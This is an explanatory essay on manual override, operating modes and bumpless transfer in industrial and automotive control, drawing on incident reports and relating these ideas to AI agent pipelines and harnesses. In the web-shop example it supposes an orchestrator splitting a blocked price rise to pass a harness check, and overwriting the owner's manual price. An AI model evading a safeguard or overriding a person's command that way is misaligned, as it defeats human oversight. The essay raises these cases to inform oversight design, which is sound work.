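# Override and Authority Handoff in Industrial and Automotive Control, and What Carries Over to AI Pipelines

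## Control loops, operating modes and AI pipelines

Override and authority handoff let a person take control of a machine from its automatic system and later give it back. Factories and cars have settled ways of doing this. A pump has a switch on its panel, a control-room display has a manual button, and a lane-keeping system yields when the driver turns the wheel hard enough. More recently, software developers have needed to let people step into pipelines where a language model plans a job, gives parts of it to other models and changes the plan when something goes wrong. Some engineers have begun to borrow from industrial control for this purpose. How much they can borrow depends on the assumptions behind the older methods, particularly that the controller stays the same from day to day and that an engineer can read how it works.

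### A tank, a pump and a setpoint

A factory draws water from a tank all day, and a pump refills it to keep it 60% full. The 60% is the setpoint, the value the system is meant to hold. A sensor measures the level. A controller, the device or program that calculates commands for the equipment, subtracts the measured level from the setpoint and converts the difference into a pump speed. The pump's motor is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and it runs at that speed. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the controller calculates a new speed.

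This is a feedback loop, because the result of each command comes back as the next measurement. Its advantage is that the controller needs no information about why the level fell, since a leak, heavy demand and a worn pump all show up as the same gap. IEEE's *Feedback control* states more generally that feedback can compensate for disturbances the designer never anticipated.

Some numbers help. Suppose a speed of 50% normally balances what the factory draws, and the controller adds two points of speed for every point the level falls short:

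speed = 50 + 2 × (60 − level)

At a level of 57% the pump runs at 56%. If the factory starts a second production line, the pump must run at 60% to keep up. The level falls until the formula gives 60%, and settles at 55%. Engineers call the remaining gap between the level and its target offset. Most controllers remove it with integral action, which adds up past error and keeps raising the speed until the gap closes. A third term, based on how fast the error is changing, completes the PID controller. Åström and Hägglund (2019) make an educated guess that billions of control loops are installed each year.

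### Modes and control authority

The operator remains responsible for the plant under automatic control. According to the US Department of Energy's *Instrumentation and Control*, a training handbook for nuclear facilities, the operator must be able to run the process by hand if the control system fails. The control station in the handbook therefore has a switch that sends the motor either the calculated speed, in automatic, or the value the operator sets with a knob, in manual.

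The state that determines whose commands reach the actuator is the mode. Whoever can have a command carried out by the motor at that moment has control authority, and a transfer of it between person and machine, in either direction, is a handoff. (The handbook also uses "mode" for the kind of arithmetic a controller does, as in "proportional mode", which is a separate matter.)

Real controllers often have more than two modes. Rockwell Automation's *Studio 5000 Logix Designer*, software for programming factory controllers, offers five. In the tank example, the setpoint would come from another control loop in Cascade and from an operator or a program in Auto, and the controller would calculate the pump speed in both modes. In Manual, an operator or a program would enter the speed directly. In Override, the speed would go to a preset value, typically a safe one. Hand usually means that somebody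 has taken over the pump at a local switch, and the controller's output copies the value coming back from there. A manual request takes priority over an automatic one, and a request for Override or Hand takes priority over both.

The mode an operator requests is not always the mode in force. *Mode Structure* (Blevins, 2012) explains that the mode setting in a standard PID block determines the source of the setpoint and the source of the output, and that it records the operator's target mode separately from the actual one. If the level sensor has failed, an operator might request automatic and not get it, so a display that showed only the requested mode would be misleading.

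### Four things people call "override"

An operator who switches to manual and sets the pump to 30% has replaced the controller's command. The pump stays at 30%, regardless of the level, until somebody switches back. This is override in the strict sense, a human action that displaces the automatic command for a time or until reset.

Lowering the setpoint from 60% to 50% is milder. The pump slows, much as it would under a manual command, but the controller still calculates every speed and responds to a leak. Some recent designs let AI change only setpoints. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), a language model proposes setpoints for a simulated distillation column, and an ordinary controller drives the actuators. This restriction limits the model's power but does not make every setpoint change safe. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes an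 AI agent for operating chemical processes during faults, gives each setpoint a permitted range but cautions that the range does not ensure a safe path for the process. At the tank, 40% and 80% might both be acceptable levels, but suddenly raising the setpoint from one to the other could leave too little water for everything else on the water main.

Pressing stop takes authority away from the controller without giving it to anyone else. That is fine for a tank that can sit half full for an hour, but dangerous if the factory needs the water for cooling. An interlock is logic that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds, and it can stop equipment without human involvement. In the simulated chemical plant of *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), interlock logic halts the whole plant as soon as its state crosses a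 limit.

A person can also disable a protection, which is called a bypass. Suppose a float switch cuts the pump at 90% so that the tank cannot overflow, and an electrician wires around the switch to test the pump. The controller keeps its authority and its setpoint, but the bypass removes the limit on the harm a wrong command can do. This is why hazardous plants put their most serious protections in separate safety instrumented systems.

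Engineers also use "override" where no person acts. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) discusses older industrial "override" schemes, in which a selector passes control of a valve from one controller to another as the process reaches a limit. Similarly, only a program can request Rockwell's Override mode. An "override active" entry in a plant log may or may not mean that a person intervened.

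### An AI pipeline that sets prices

A language model only produces text, so it needs ordinary software around it, called a harness, to act. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) describes a cycle in which the harness sends the model a request, runs any actions in the reply, includes the results in the next request and repeats until the job is finished. A tool call is the model's request for an action, such as editing a file. Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision", because the harness can run the call, refuse it or ask a person first. In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) requires every harness to have at least one control that works whatever the model outputs, such as a cap on the number of tool calls. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses "agent" to mean the whole system that connects model calls to outside action.

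When a system has several agents, an orchestrator splits the task into steps, assigns them to agents and replans. In *Orchestrator workers* (2024), a recipe from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, a central model looks at each task before choosing subtasks for the worker models. AWS's *Workflow for orchestration* describes the same arrangement. De Macedo uses "orchestrator" for nearly the opposite, a fixed chain of steps that no observation can alter. An orchestrator that plans is harder to supervise than a fixed chain because nobody wrote its plan in advance.

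One example is a web shop that wants a 30% margin on everything it sells, where the margin is the share of the price left after the cost of the goods. One agent reads costs from suppliers' price lists, another writes prices to the shop's catalogue, and an orchestrator directs both. A kettle costs the shop €21 and sells for €30. One morning the cost agent reports €24.50, which cuts the margin to 18%. The orchestrator calculates that the price should be €35, and the price agent issues a tool call to write it.

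Ordinary code in the harness checks every price and rejects any single change of more than 10%. This change is nearly 17%, so the write fails, and the orchestrator receives the reason and replans. It might have the cost agent read the list again, in case €24.50 was for a larger kettle, or it might raise the price to €33 today and €35 tomorrow. Splitting the rise passes the check, but whether it is sensible or an evasion depends on why the shop set the limit.

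| Part of the loop | Tank | Web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Level sensor | Cost agent's reading, set against the current price |
| Setpoint | 60% full | 30% margin |
| Controller | Speed formula | Orchestrator and price agent |
| Command | Pump speed | Tool call with a new price |
| Actuator | Pump motor | Software that changes the catalogue |

The harness can correspond to several parts of the tank's control system. It carries commands, as the wiring does, and it can also hold the interlock (the 10% check) and, if the developers have built one, the mode switch.

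All four kinds of "override" are possible in the shop. The owner can type in a price of €32, lower the target margin to 25%, halt the pipeline or switch off the 10% check. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of 22 agent systems, draws part of this distinction. It separates interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user assumes control. It also warns of user-written rules that disable an agent's safeguards. But typing €32 into the catalogue has a weaker effect than turning the pump's knob, because the pump is in manual and stays there. Unless the harness has some equivalent of manual mode, the orchestrator can write €35 over the owner's price an hour later.

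### Where the likeness is loose

The shop's pipeline can read the wrong row of a price list, an error unlike the drift of a tank's level sensor. The tank's setpoint is a number in a subtraction, while the shop's may be one sentence among many in a prompt. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) tested a language model as the controller and found that asking it to use the actuator less consistently reduced actuator use across several variants. So the prompt carries both the target and the manner of pursuing it, which a plant sets separately. The kettle's margin changes as soon as its price does, because it is calculated from the price, whereas the tank's water takes time to rise. Customers take time to react to the price, and no sensor in this loop measures their reaction.

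*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, compares the time a model takes to answer to the delay in a sensor or actuator, which control theory has well-developed tools for handling. This seems right, because a price calculated from old costs is out of date in the same way as a pump command calculated from an old level reading. The survey also compares the model's output in tokens, the chunks of text it produces, to quantisation, the rounding of a signal to fixed steps. This comparison is weaker because rounding error usually has a known maximum, while the error from misreading an invoice does not.

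Researchers disagree about which part of an AI pipeline is the controller. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness as the controller and the model as the policy it governs. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) treats the model as the plant, meaning the thing being controlled. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes a third approach, which gives each feedback loop its own agent and resolves conflicts by fixed priority, similar to Rockwell's ranking of modes. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) finds that the field is fragmented and lacks a unified framework. For questions of override, the definition used for the tank is good enough, so the controller is whatever decides the command. In the shop, that is the orchestrator together with the price agent.

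### Fixed and inspectable

The tank's controller has two properties that are easy to confuse. First, it is fixed, which means its behaviour changes only through a reviewed modification. For example, one engineer might propose raising the gain from 2 to 3, and another would check the proposal before anyone loads it. Second, it is inspectable, which means a person can read its rules and internal state and use them to predict its output. Anyone with the formula can work out that the pump will run at 66% when the level is 52%.

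The weights (learned numbers) of a frozen language model no longer change, but an engineer who has all of them may still be unable to tell from them what price the orchestrator will propose. Running a copy of the model gives the answer for only one input, while the tank's formula covers every level.

The reverse case is a simple adaptive controller. Suppose the tank's controller halves its own gain whenever the level has crossed 60% more than six times in an hour. An engineer can work out the next speed from that rule and today's gain, so the controller is inspectable. It is not fixed, because by March the rule may have produced a gain that nobody approved when the rule passed review in January.

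A pipeline can perform differently even when its model stays the same. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, under one harness and 55.4% under another. Changing the model can also make part of a harness obsolete. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes adding resets to a harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold. Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets were useless. Before calling the shop's pipeline constant, its owner would have to put the model version, prompts, tools and harness under review. Even then, the same input might produce different outputs by chance, as with the model that *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* describes as "frozen but stochastic".

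Memory is harder to classify. The tank controller's running total of error changes every second, but it is still the same controller because its rule for using the total stays the same. An agent that saves a note to ignore one supplier's price lists, and reads it the next morning, has come closer to rewriting its rules. The definition of "fixed" does not clearly settle whether that agent qualifies.

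A good log doesn't make a controller inspectable either. *Large Language Models for Control* lists as an advantage that a model's decisions come in natural language, which people can record and audit. The shop's owner could use such a record to find out which price changed and what reason the model gave. But Feng and colleagues point out that visible reasoning helps only so far as it is faithful to the agent's internal process. Even a faithful account of past prices would not let the owner work out what the orchestrator will do with the next price list.

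## The hand-off-auto switch on a pump motor

On many pump panels, an operator can override the pump's controller using only a three-position knob marked Hand, Off and Auto, with two electrical contacts behind it. The operator does not need to be able to predict the controller's next command.

### Two paths to one coil

The tank's pump in the earlier example ran at variable speed, but the switch is easier to follow on a pump that is either on or off. Suppose the controller starts the pump when the level falls to 55% and stops it at 65%. To start the pump, the controller closes a small contact that feeds the coil of a contactor, a heavy-duty relay. The coil pulls shut a set of larger contacts, and the motor's current flows through these contacts, not through the controller.

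The selector switch sits in the coil's circuit. In the version that Schneider Electric's *How can manual override of an automatic control system be implemented?* describes, both of its contacts are normally open, so each conducts only when the knob closes it. Turning the knob to Auto closes a contact in series with the controller's. Current has to pass through both, so the pump runs only when the controller calls for water. Turning the knob to Hand closes the other contact, which forms a parallel path around the controller's, and the pump runs whatever the level. In Off both paths are open and the pump stops. As a formula:

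pump runs = (Auto AND controller's contact closed) OR Hand

This knob has no spring, so it stays where the operator leaves it.

Hand does not always start the motor. In GE Power Management's *MM3 Motor Manager 3*, the manual for a motor-protection unit, it only makes a pair of Start and Stop buttons live. After a power cut, a motor wired this way normally stays still until somebody presses Start, whereas a pump on the simpler circuit restarts in Hand as soon as the power returns. The manual also warns that the Stop button at the motor does nothing in Auto. Anyone who runs to a leaking pump and hits that button had better know where the selector is. (A stop key on the front of the unit works in both positions.)

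Off is usually the middle position on a hand-off-auto switch. When rivecar44, an engineer in Chicago, asked an electricians' forum why, one reply described a pump with a leaking gasket. The operator has been running the pump in Hand from a local station and stops it there, but the selector on the main panel is still in Hand and the tank is low. If Auto were between Hand and Off, turning the selector to Off would briefly start the pump and spray fluid. Another member preferred the order Hand, Auto, Off because the motor keeps running as control passes to the program. With Off in the middle, the pump loses its run command for a moment at every handoff, which hardly matters when filling a tank but can matter for a process that needs a smooth return to Auto.

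### When the controller has crashed or is wrong

If the program crashes with its contact open, the pump will never start in Auto. Switching to Hand starts it because the current then bypasses that contact. If the contact sticks closed, the pump will never stop in Auto. Switching to Off stops it by opening a different contact in the same path. Neither remedy needs the controller to receive a message or run any code.

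Automatic control can fail to start a pump when it is needed or run one when it isn't. In April 2023 a contractor in Kansas removed the wrong wires from the panel of a sewage pumping station, and the pumps would not start in Auto. According to the City of Leavenworth's *Sanitary Sewer Overflow Reported on April 13, 2023 at 400 Eisenhower Road* (2023), staff who had come to check on the contractor saw sewage escaping, turned the pumps on and stopped the overflow at an estimated 150 gallons. NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 21, 2022* (2022) describes a pump that ran when it shouldn't have at Urenco's uranium plant in New Mexico. A level transmitter on a generator's fuel tank failed and gave a low reading, which automatically started the transfer pump, and diesel spilled onto the gravel outside. The automatic system responded as designed to a false reading. An Off position would stop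 such a pump just as well as one whose program had crashed.

The switch depends on the starter. If the contactor's main contacts have welded together, turning the switch to Off opens the coil circuit but does not stop the pump, and somebody has to cut the supply further upstream. If the control circuit has lost power, Hand will not start the pump. For similar reasons, an electrician locks out the supply at the starter before reaching into the machine, rather than relying on Off.

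### Which protections survive in Hand

Beside the contactor is a thermal overload relay, which heats up with the motor's current and opens a contact if the motor draws too much for too long. That contact normally sits in the wire that the Auto and Hand paths share on their way to the coil, so it can stop the pump in either position:

pump runs = overload contact closed AND ((Auto AND controller's contact closed) OR Hand)

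Suppose the tank's pump draws from a well, and the controller's program opens the controller's contact to stop the pump before the well runs dry. In Hand, the current bypasses that contact, so the protection is gone, even though the program is still running and may still display "low well" on a screen. The overload relay is unlikely to prevent damage to the pump's seals or a flooded floor, because it is designed to protect the motor's windings from excess current. A centrifugal pump running dry usually draws less current than normal, and one that is overfilling a tank draws about the usual amount.

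The float switch that cuts the pump at 90% could go either way, depending on where the electrician put it.

| Protection | Where it breaks the circuit | Works in Auto | Works in Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal overload relay | Wire shared by both paths | Yes | Yes |
| 90% float switch, wired after the selector | Wire shared by both paths | Yes | Yes |
| 90% float switch, wired beside the controller | Auto path only | Yes | No |
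| Low-well cut-out in the program | Controller's contact | Yes | No |

Designers disagree about how much Hand should bypass. One forum member described a plant where it bypassed every interlock except the overload relay. Hand was mostly used there only to test a lockout, and a spring returned the knob to the centre. An electrician would hold the knob in Hand to see the machine run, lock out the starter, then try Hand again to confirm that the machine stayed still. On motors with variable-speed drives, Hand ran the motor slowly, at 15 hertz. The missing interlocks are easier to accept when somebody has to hold the knob and the motor is barely turning.

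The same plant, however, used knobs that stayed in Hand for its reactors' cooling-water pumps, so that operators could keep the water moving if the process control failed. An extra contact on the switch set the temperature mixing valve to cooling water only. This contact is worth copying, because running the pump in Hand would have done little good if the valve had stayed wherever the failed controller left it.

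Fuel tanks for generators can have a partial override. The manual for an *Overflow-Return Tank, Option 383* describes a Manual position that overrides every float switch except the one for high fuel level. The operator can ignore the normal starting and stopping levels but can't pump past the high level.

A hard-wired protection is still no use if it guards only one of two paths. At a chemical plant in Petrolia, Pennsylvania, operators pumped oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid, into process tanks. A level switch, independent of the control system, cut the pumps' normal power supply when a tank was dangerously full. Before 1980 the plant had also installed an emergency supply, meant to be temporary, without that cut-out. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Uncontrolled Oleum Release* (2009) describes how operators came to use both supplies at once to finish sooner. Electrically, the emergency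 socket bypassed the protection in the same way that a switch's Hand position can.

On 11 October 2008 an operator used the control-room console to stop the pump on the normal power supply, believed he had also stopped the one on the emergency supply, and left the plant. The second pump kept running and the tank overflowed. Emergency responders ordered about 2,500 residents to evacuate or shelter indoors. The console did not show whether a pump on the emergency supply was running, so the operator could not use it to discover his mistake.

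### Reporting the switch position to the controller

One more contact on the selector, closed only in Auto and wired to one of the controller's inputs, gives the controller most of what it needs. When that input turns off, the program can show "not in Auto" on the operator's screen, stop relying on that pump and start another if the process needs one. A second signal, from an auxiliary contact on the contactor, shows whether the starter has closed. If GE Power Management's unit doesn't receive this signal within a second of its start command, it raises an alarm and withdraws the command.

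The two signals are most useful together. If the controller commands a stop and the contactor stays closed, the cause might be a welded contact or a person running the pump in Hand, and the selector's contact shows which. Without that contact, the program may report a fault that doesn't exist or keep issuing commands that have no effect. A controller with integral action will also keep accumulating an error it cannot correct while the pump is in Hand, so its output may be wrong when the pump returns to Auto.

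Scotland's drinking-water regulator, DWQR, has investigated several cases of this kind. At Roberton in October 2009, neither of two coagulant pumps would start in automatic after a shutdown, so staff set the standby pump to manual and left the other in automatic. That evening the automatic pump started by itself, and both pumps dosed the water at once. DWQR's *Roberton WTW Aluminium Dosing Control Failure Incident* (2010) reports that residual aluminium in the water leaving the works was above the limit for around 16 hours. A program that registered the standby pump as running in manual could have held the other one off. Scottish Water's remedy was downstream of the pumps. It connected the coagulant flow meter to the remote monitoring system, with alarms, because a flow meter detects a double dose regardless of the switch positions.

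A valve in the wrong mode can also prevent a shutdown from fully stopping the flow. DWQR's *South Moorhouse WTW Coagulation Failure* (2017) describes an operator who shut down a treatment works because aluminium was rising, then noticed that one of its two water sources was still flowing in. Somebody had left the inlet valve in manual after a fault the month before. A faulty dosing pump also contributed to the incident, but the valve had been in the wrong mode for weeks before it was discovered during the emergency.

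Even good feedback from the starter can fail to show a mode set somewhere else. At Forehill in May 2024, maintenance staff left a chlorine dosing pump in "pause". The works later made a routine switch to that pump, and no chlorine flowed. DWQR's *Forehill WTW Loss of disinfection* (2024) reports that the programmable controller did not recognise the fault. If the pause was a setting on the pump itself, a contact on its starter could have shown the pump as running.

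### Place of control and mode of control

In *Clear Up Your HOA Confusion* (Maintenance Technology, 2016), control engineer Josh Niemi objects that the hand-off-auto label mixes the location of control ("Hand") with the mode of control ("Auto"). Location is where the command comes from: the starter itself (Hand), buttons near the motor (Local), or a programmable controller some distance away (Remote). Mode is how the command is determined, either from process conditions (Auto) or as a fixed value set by an operator (Manual).

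The distinction matters because a pump can be in Remote and Manual at once. When an operator in the control room clicks "manual" and "start", the programmable controller closes its contact in response to the click instead of the tank level. A person now has control authority, but the command still travels through the controller. If the controller crashes, the on-screen button stops working, while Hand at the starter still works. An operator who has learned that "manual always works" might be thinking of either control.

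Labels are more confusing when a pump has several switches. If the switch on the starter is in Hand and another in the control room is in Auto, a newcomer can't tell which takes precedence. Niemi recommends Local-Off-Remote or Hand-Off-Remote for a switch that sets where the pump is controlled from, and Manual-Off-Auto for a switch that sets the mode. He advises against mixed labels such as Local-Off-Auto, and against two switches with the same label on one machine, unless the application requires them.

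Software versions of the switch can also lose behaviour that was built into the wiring. On a Siemens support forum, RVS.wick (2019) advised a user whose motor kept running when control returned from local to remote. The standard software block keeps the motor running by design, unless it returns to automatic, where it follows the automatic command. The user wanted the motor to pass through Off first, as a physical selector usually forces it to, and had to write extra logic for this.

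### Left in Hand, left in Off

In January 2018, the automatic shut-off on a fuel tank at a learning centre in Bethel, Alaska, was not working. Maintenance staff ran the pump manually to move diesel from a 4,000-gallon tank into a smaller day tank, and left it on. The day tank overflowed some time between 5 p.m. and 8 a.m. the next day. *Day Tank Overflow of Diesel* (2018), from the state's environmental agency, ADEC, puts the loss at about 3,000 gallons. Manual control was a reasonable response to the broken shut-off, but it meant that whoever ran the pump also had to stop it. The manual for an *Overflow-Return Pump And Controller Added To Day Tank, Option 390* lists a switch left in Manual as a cause of overfilling, and describes an added high float switch that disables the fill pump.

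One remedy is to limit how long a pump can run in Hand. MassDEP (2016), the Massachusetts environmental regulator, accepts a hand-off-auto switch with a timer or a spring for chemicals such as chlorine, where too much or too little could endanger the public, if the pump shuts down after at most an hour in Hand. It also requires signs whenever a dosing pump is in manual and recommends an alarm. The pump's wiring must not let anyone override the safety shutdowns, though the rules allow a separate service socket without interlocks, also on a one-hour timer.

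Whether an hour is short enough depends on the tank. Say the water tank holds 20,000 litres and is 60% full, the pump delivers 200 litres a minute, and the factory draws 100. In Hand, the tank gains 100 litres a minute and would overflow after 80 minutes, so a one-hour timer stops the pump when the tank is 90% full. At night the factory draws nothing, so the tank gains 200 litres a minute and overflows after 40 minutes, with 20 minutes left on the timer. A float switch wired after the selector would stop the pump before the tank overflowed in both cases.

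MassDEP's *Emergency Report Form 1* (2008), a specimen form the regulator uses as a teaching example, describes a similar but invented accident. An operator leaves a sodium hydroxide pump in manual after a day's work. The main water pumps stop when the tank is full, but the chemical pump keeps running, and in the morning about 15 customers suffer burns. The alarm works, but nobody has connected the device that telephones the operator.

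A timer or a spring also has a drawback, because it leaves the pump in Off instead of Auto. Off is harmless for a pump that fills a diesel tank, but it can let a sewage well overflow. On 1 September 2017 a maintenance worker at a food factory in Worcestershire serviced the sewage pumps and failed to switch them back on. Water Magazine's *Two companies prosecuted for Worcestershire brook pollution* (2024) reports that on 4 September, while the pollution was under way, he told the factory that the station was "working ok". The alarm did not go off because he had fitted it too high in the well that April. The effluent overflowed into a lagoon, escaped through a broken sluice gate and polluted three kilometres of a brook. Investigators counted 86 dead fish and estimated that hundreds had died.

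In April 2025, a contractor at Sandy Loch left a brine pump in "stop" after routine maintenance, and the site's operators did not check it. DWQR's *Sandy Loch WTW Loss of Disinfection* (2025) found that disinfection was compromised for several hours. This is a good reason for the selector's contact to report "not in Auto" instead of "in Hand", so that one signal covers a switch left in either Hand or Off. It is also a reason to use a timed Hand only where a stopped pump is less dangerous than one left running. The reactor cooling pumps described on the electricians' forum had no spring because stopping them was the greater danger.

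### What the switch requires

The switch needs a single identifiable path to the actuator. Everything that can start the tank's pump has to go through one coil, so that opening one circuit stops the pump. The plant in Petrolia had two supplies, and stopping one pump at the console left the other running. At Roberton each pump had its own mode, and neither setting controlled the total dose.

It also has to be outside the controller, so that a crash or a bad program cannot disable it. Niemi's remote manual mode does not meet this requirement. Neither does a physical knob wired only to one of the controller's inputs, because it works only if the program acts on it. That knob looks the same on the panel as one that bypasses the controller, and only the wiring diagram or a test with the controller switched off will tell them apart.

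Someone also has to be on site to run the equipment. At Roberton, the standby operator arrived three hours after the low-pH alarm, and a manual switch would have made no difference during that time. The operator needs to see the process too. If the tank's only level display comes from the controller that has just crashed, an operator filling the tank in Hand can't see the level, so the switch needs a sight glass or a separate gauge alongside it.

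The controller affects the pump only by opening or closing one contact, so the circuit works the same way however the controller makes its decisions. An electrician could replace the level program with a kitchen timer or a neural network without changing the wiring. Stop points in AI systems can use the same property if every action has to pass through something like that contact. The person at the switch still has to notice that the controller is wrong, but with a water tank, looking at the gauge is usually enough.

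## Returning a process loop from manual to automatic

Unlike a pump on a hand-off-auto switch, which is either running or stopped, a valve can rest anywhere between closed and fully open, so its controller can be wrong in more ways when it takes over again. If an operator has found the right position by hand and the controller calculates a different one, the valve jumps when the operator presses Auto. Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, a change of mode that causes no sudden jump in the command sent to the actuator. For the most common kind of controller, this means correcting one stored number before the controller takes over.

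### The controller's memory

Suppose a control valve now regulates the water flowing into the tank, in place of the variable-speed pump. Its controller is proportional-integral, or PI:

u = K·e + I

dI/dt = K·e / Ti

Here u is the commanded valve position, as a percentage of fully open. The error e is the setpoint minus the measured level. The gain K converts error into valve movement, and I is the integral term, a running total built up from past errors. The second line gives how fast I changes, which depends on the integral time Ti, in seconds.

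With K = 2 and Ti = 100 seconds, if the level stays 2 points below the setpoint, K·e contributes a constant 4 points and I grows by 2 × 2 / 100 = 0.04 points a second. After 100 seconds, I has added another 4 points. Rockwell Automation's *Enhanced PID (PIDE)* defines the integral time as the time the integral term takes to repeat the proportional term's response.

Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, prove that a loop with integral action can settle only at its setpoint, even if the process is nonlinear. They also cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong in which 94.4% of the controllers were PI. The drawback is that the integral term, I, depends on the whole history of the loop and may still reflect conditions that ended an hour ago, whereas the proportional term, K·e, is right as soon as the sensor gives a reading.

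### A drop of 21 points

The setpoint is 60%, the level is 58%, and the stored I is 40. An operator working in manual has moved the valve to 65, where the inflow matches what the factory draws and the level holds still. The operator presses Auto, and the controller calculates:

u = 2 × (60 − 58) + 40 = 44

The valve closes by 21 points in one step, although the level was already too low. If the error stayed at 2, the integral term would take 525 seconds, nearly nine minutes, to reopen the valve by 21 points. The falling level increases the error and speeds up the recovery, but the tank still loses water unnecessarily.

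K, Ti and the sensor are all fine. The 40 was probably right when the operator took over, and the factory has since started to draw more. The remedy is to choose the I that makes the formula give the valve's present position:

I = 65 − 2 × 2 = 61

The output now starts at 4 + 61 = 65 and rises by 0.04 points a second while the level stays at 58%. Engineers call this back-calculation because it uses the output to solve the formula for the stored term. The instruction in Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* does this calculation automatically for as long as the loop is in manual.

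MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer Between Manual and PID Control* simulates the switch to automatic with and without the controller tracking the manual signal beforehand. The manual signal brings the process to its target of 40, and the controller takes over after 150 seconds. The measured output shows no bump when the controller has been tracking, but otherwise the disturbance is so large that MathWorks plots it on a scale running to 600 instead of 50.

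Switching from automatic to manual needs the same care. If the operator's manual value is still 30 from last week, pressing Manual sends the valve to 30. Rockwell's PIDE block avoids this by copying the current output into the manual value on every cycle when the operator is not using that value.

### Windup

The example assumed that I stayed constant while the operator was in charge. The result is worse if the controller keeps integrating. Suppose the operator holds the level at 55% for ten minutes while a technician inspects a fitting near the waterline. The error is 5, so I grows by 2 × 5 / 100 = 0.1 points a second, or 60 points in ten minutes, and climbs from 40 to 100. When the operator presses Auto, the formula gives 110, and the valve opens fully.

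The integral term cannot start to shrink until the level rises above the setpoint. Removing 60 points from it takes ten minutes with the level at 65%, or 25 minutes at 62%. Engineers call the build-up of this term windup, and a long overshoot usually follows it.

Integral windup can happen without anyone taking over, whenever an actuator reaches its limit. In Åström and Murray's simulation, a car on cruise control meets a hill so steep that the throttle opens fully. The car returns to its set speed 20 seconds later, but by then the integral is so large that the throttle stays open, and the car overshoots and needs another 15 seconds to settle. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, simulates a heating plant that shuts down overnight while its controller keeps calculating. After eight hours of accumulated error, the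 controller holds the heating valve fully open in the morning, and the room overshoots by more than 6 °C. Disabling the controller overnight keeps the overshoot below half a degree.

According to *PID Control*, a chapter in a textbook by Åström and Hägglund, makers of analogue controllers understood windup well but often kept their remedies as trade secrets. Engineers had to rediscover the problem when controllers became digital.

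The simplest fix is to freeze the integral term whenever the controller's output is not driving the valve. This prevents windup but doesn't make the transfer bumpless. In the first example, the integral term was frozen at 40, and the valve still dropped to 44.

### Following the operator's hand

A controller can deal with both problems by tracking, which means that its internal state follows the command actually in use. Tracking adds one term to the integral:

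dI/dt = K·e / Ti + (u_actual − u) / Tt

Here u_actual is the valve's actual position, u is the position the controller would command, and Tt is the tracking time constant, in seconds. In normal automatic operation the two positions are equal, so the new term is zero. In manual they differ, and the new term moves I until u is close to the operator's value. The term also adjusts I when the valve reaches a limit. If the formula gives 110 and the valve stops at 100, the difference of −10 pushes I down. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as the most widely implemented remedy for windup in industry.

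The match is not quite exact, because the ordinary integral term is still pushing. The two terms balance when dI/dt is zero, which gives:

u = u_actual + K·e·Tt / Ti

In the example, u settles at 65 + 0.04 × Tt. With Tt at 10 seconds, the controller starts at 65.4, too close to 65 for anyone to notice. With Tt at 100 seconds, it starts at 69. Åström and Murray note that tracking is ideal only when the error term is zero.

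This matters because many engineers set Tt equal to Ti. Caparroz and colleagues report that several authors recommend this for PI controllers, that others prefer a smaller value, and that no systematic guideline is widely accepted. In *Anti-windup, bumpless, and conditioned transfer techniques for PID controllers*, Peng, Vrancic and Hanus (1996) favour conditioning for most applications, which is equivalent to Tt = Ti for a PI controller. Most of this advice concerns valves at their limits. For a return from manual, Tt = Ti leaves a bump of K·e, or 4 points here, so a shorter Tt is better.

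Tt also determines how long the controller takes to catch up. Starting from 44 with Tt at 10 seconds, u reaches about 64 after half a minute. If the operator then moves the valve from 65 to 75 and presses Auto immediately, u is still near 65 and the valve drops back almost 10 points. Recalculating I in full on every cycle removes this delay, but makes the result depend on a single reading. If the level sensor briefly reads 57% at the moment of transfer, I becomes 59 instead of 61, and the valve closes by 2 points once the reading recovers.

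### Storing the last command

Some controllers avoid the separate total. They calculate only the change in the command and add it to the previous command:

new u = last u + K × (change in e) + K·e·Δt / Ti

Δt is the time between calculations. Starting from the operator's 65 with a steady error of 2, the command one second later is 65.04. There is no old value of I to cause a jump. Partly for this reason, Sundström, Hägglund and colleagues chose this incremental form for the code they published in *Reference Implementation of the PID Controller*. The idea is much older than computers. In some early controllers, a motor drove the valve directly, and the valve's position served as the running total.

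The "last u" must still be the command in use. If someone has moved the valve from a local station, the controller's last command is out of date. Sundström and colleagues' code has a separate input that lets the program supply the actual command.

### Controllers without integral action

The tank's original formula, 50 + 2 × (60 − level), had no integral to correct. The 50 in it is a bias, a constant that the engineer chose to suit normal demand. With the valve at 65 and the level at 58%, the formula gives 54, so a return to automatic would close the valve by 11 points. Rockwell's PID instruction prevents this by changing the bias:

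bias = 65 − 2 × 2 = 61

The transfer is smooth, but the bias stays at 61 because the controller has no integral action to correct it. When demand returns to the level that a half-open valve can supply, the tank will settle at 65.5% instead of 60%, because 61 + 2 × (60 − 65.5) = 50. The handoff has permanently changed how the controller behaves without anyone reviewing the change.

Rockwell lets an engineer turn this off with the .NOBC setting, which keeps the bias at 50 and brings back the bump. Sundström and colleagues' code restores its fixed bias whenever the integral gain is zero, so in this example it would also move the valve to 54. The better choice depends on whether a sudden movement or a lasting offset does more harm. For a tank with plenty of room, the bump is probably the smaller problem, since the controller goes back to the behaviour its engineer intended.

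### A smooth return can undo the operator's work

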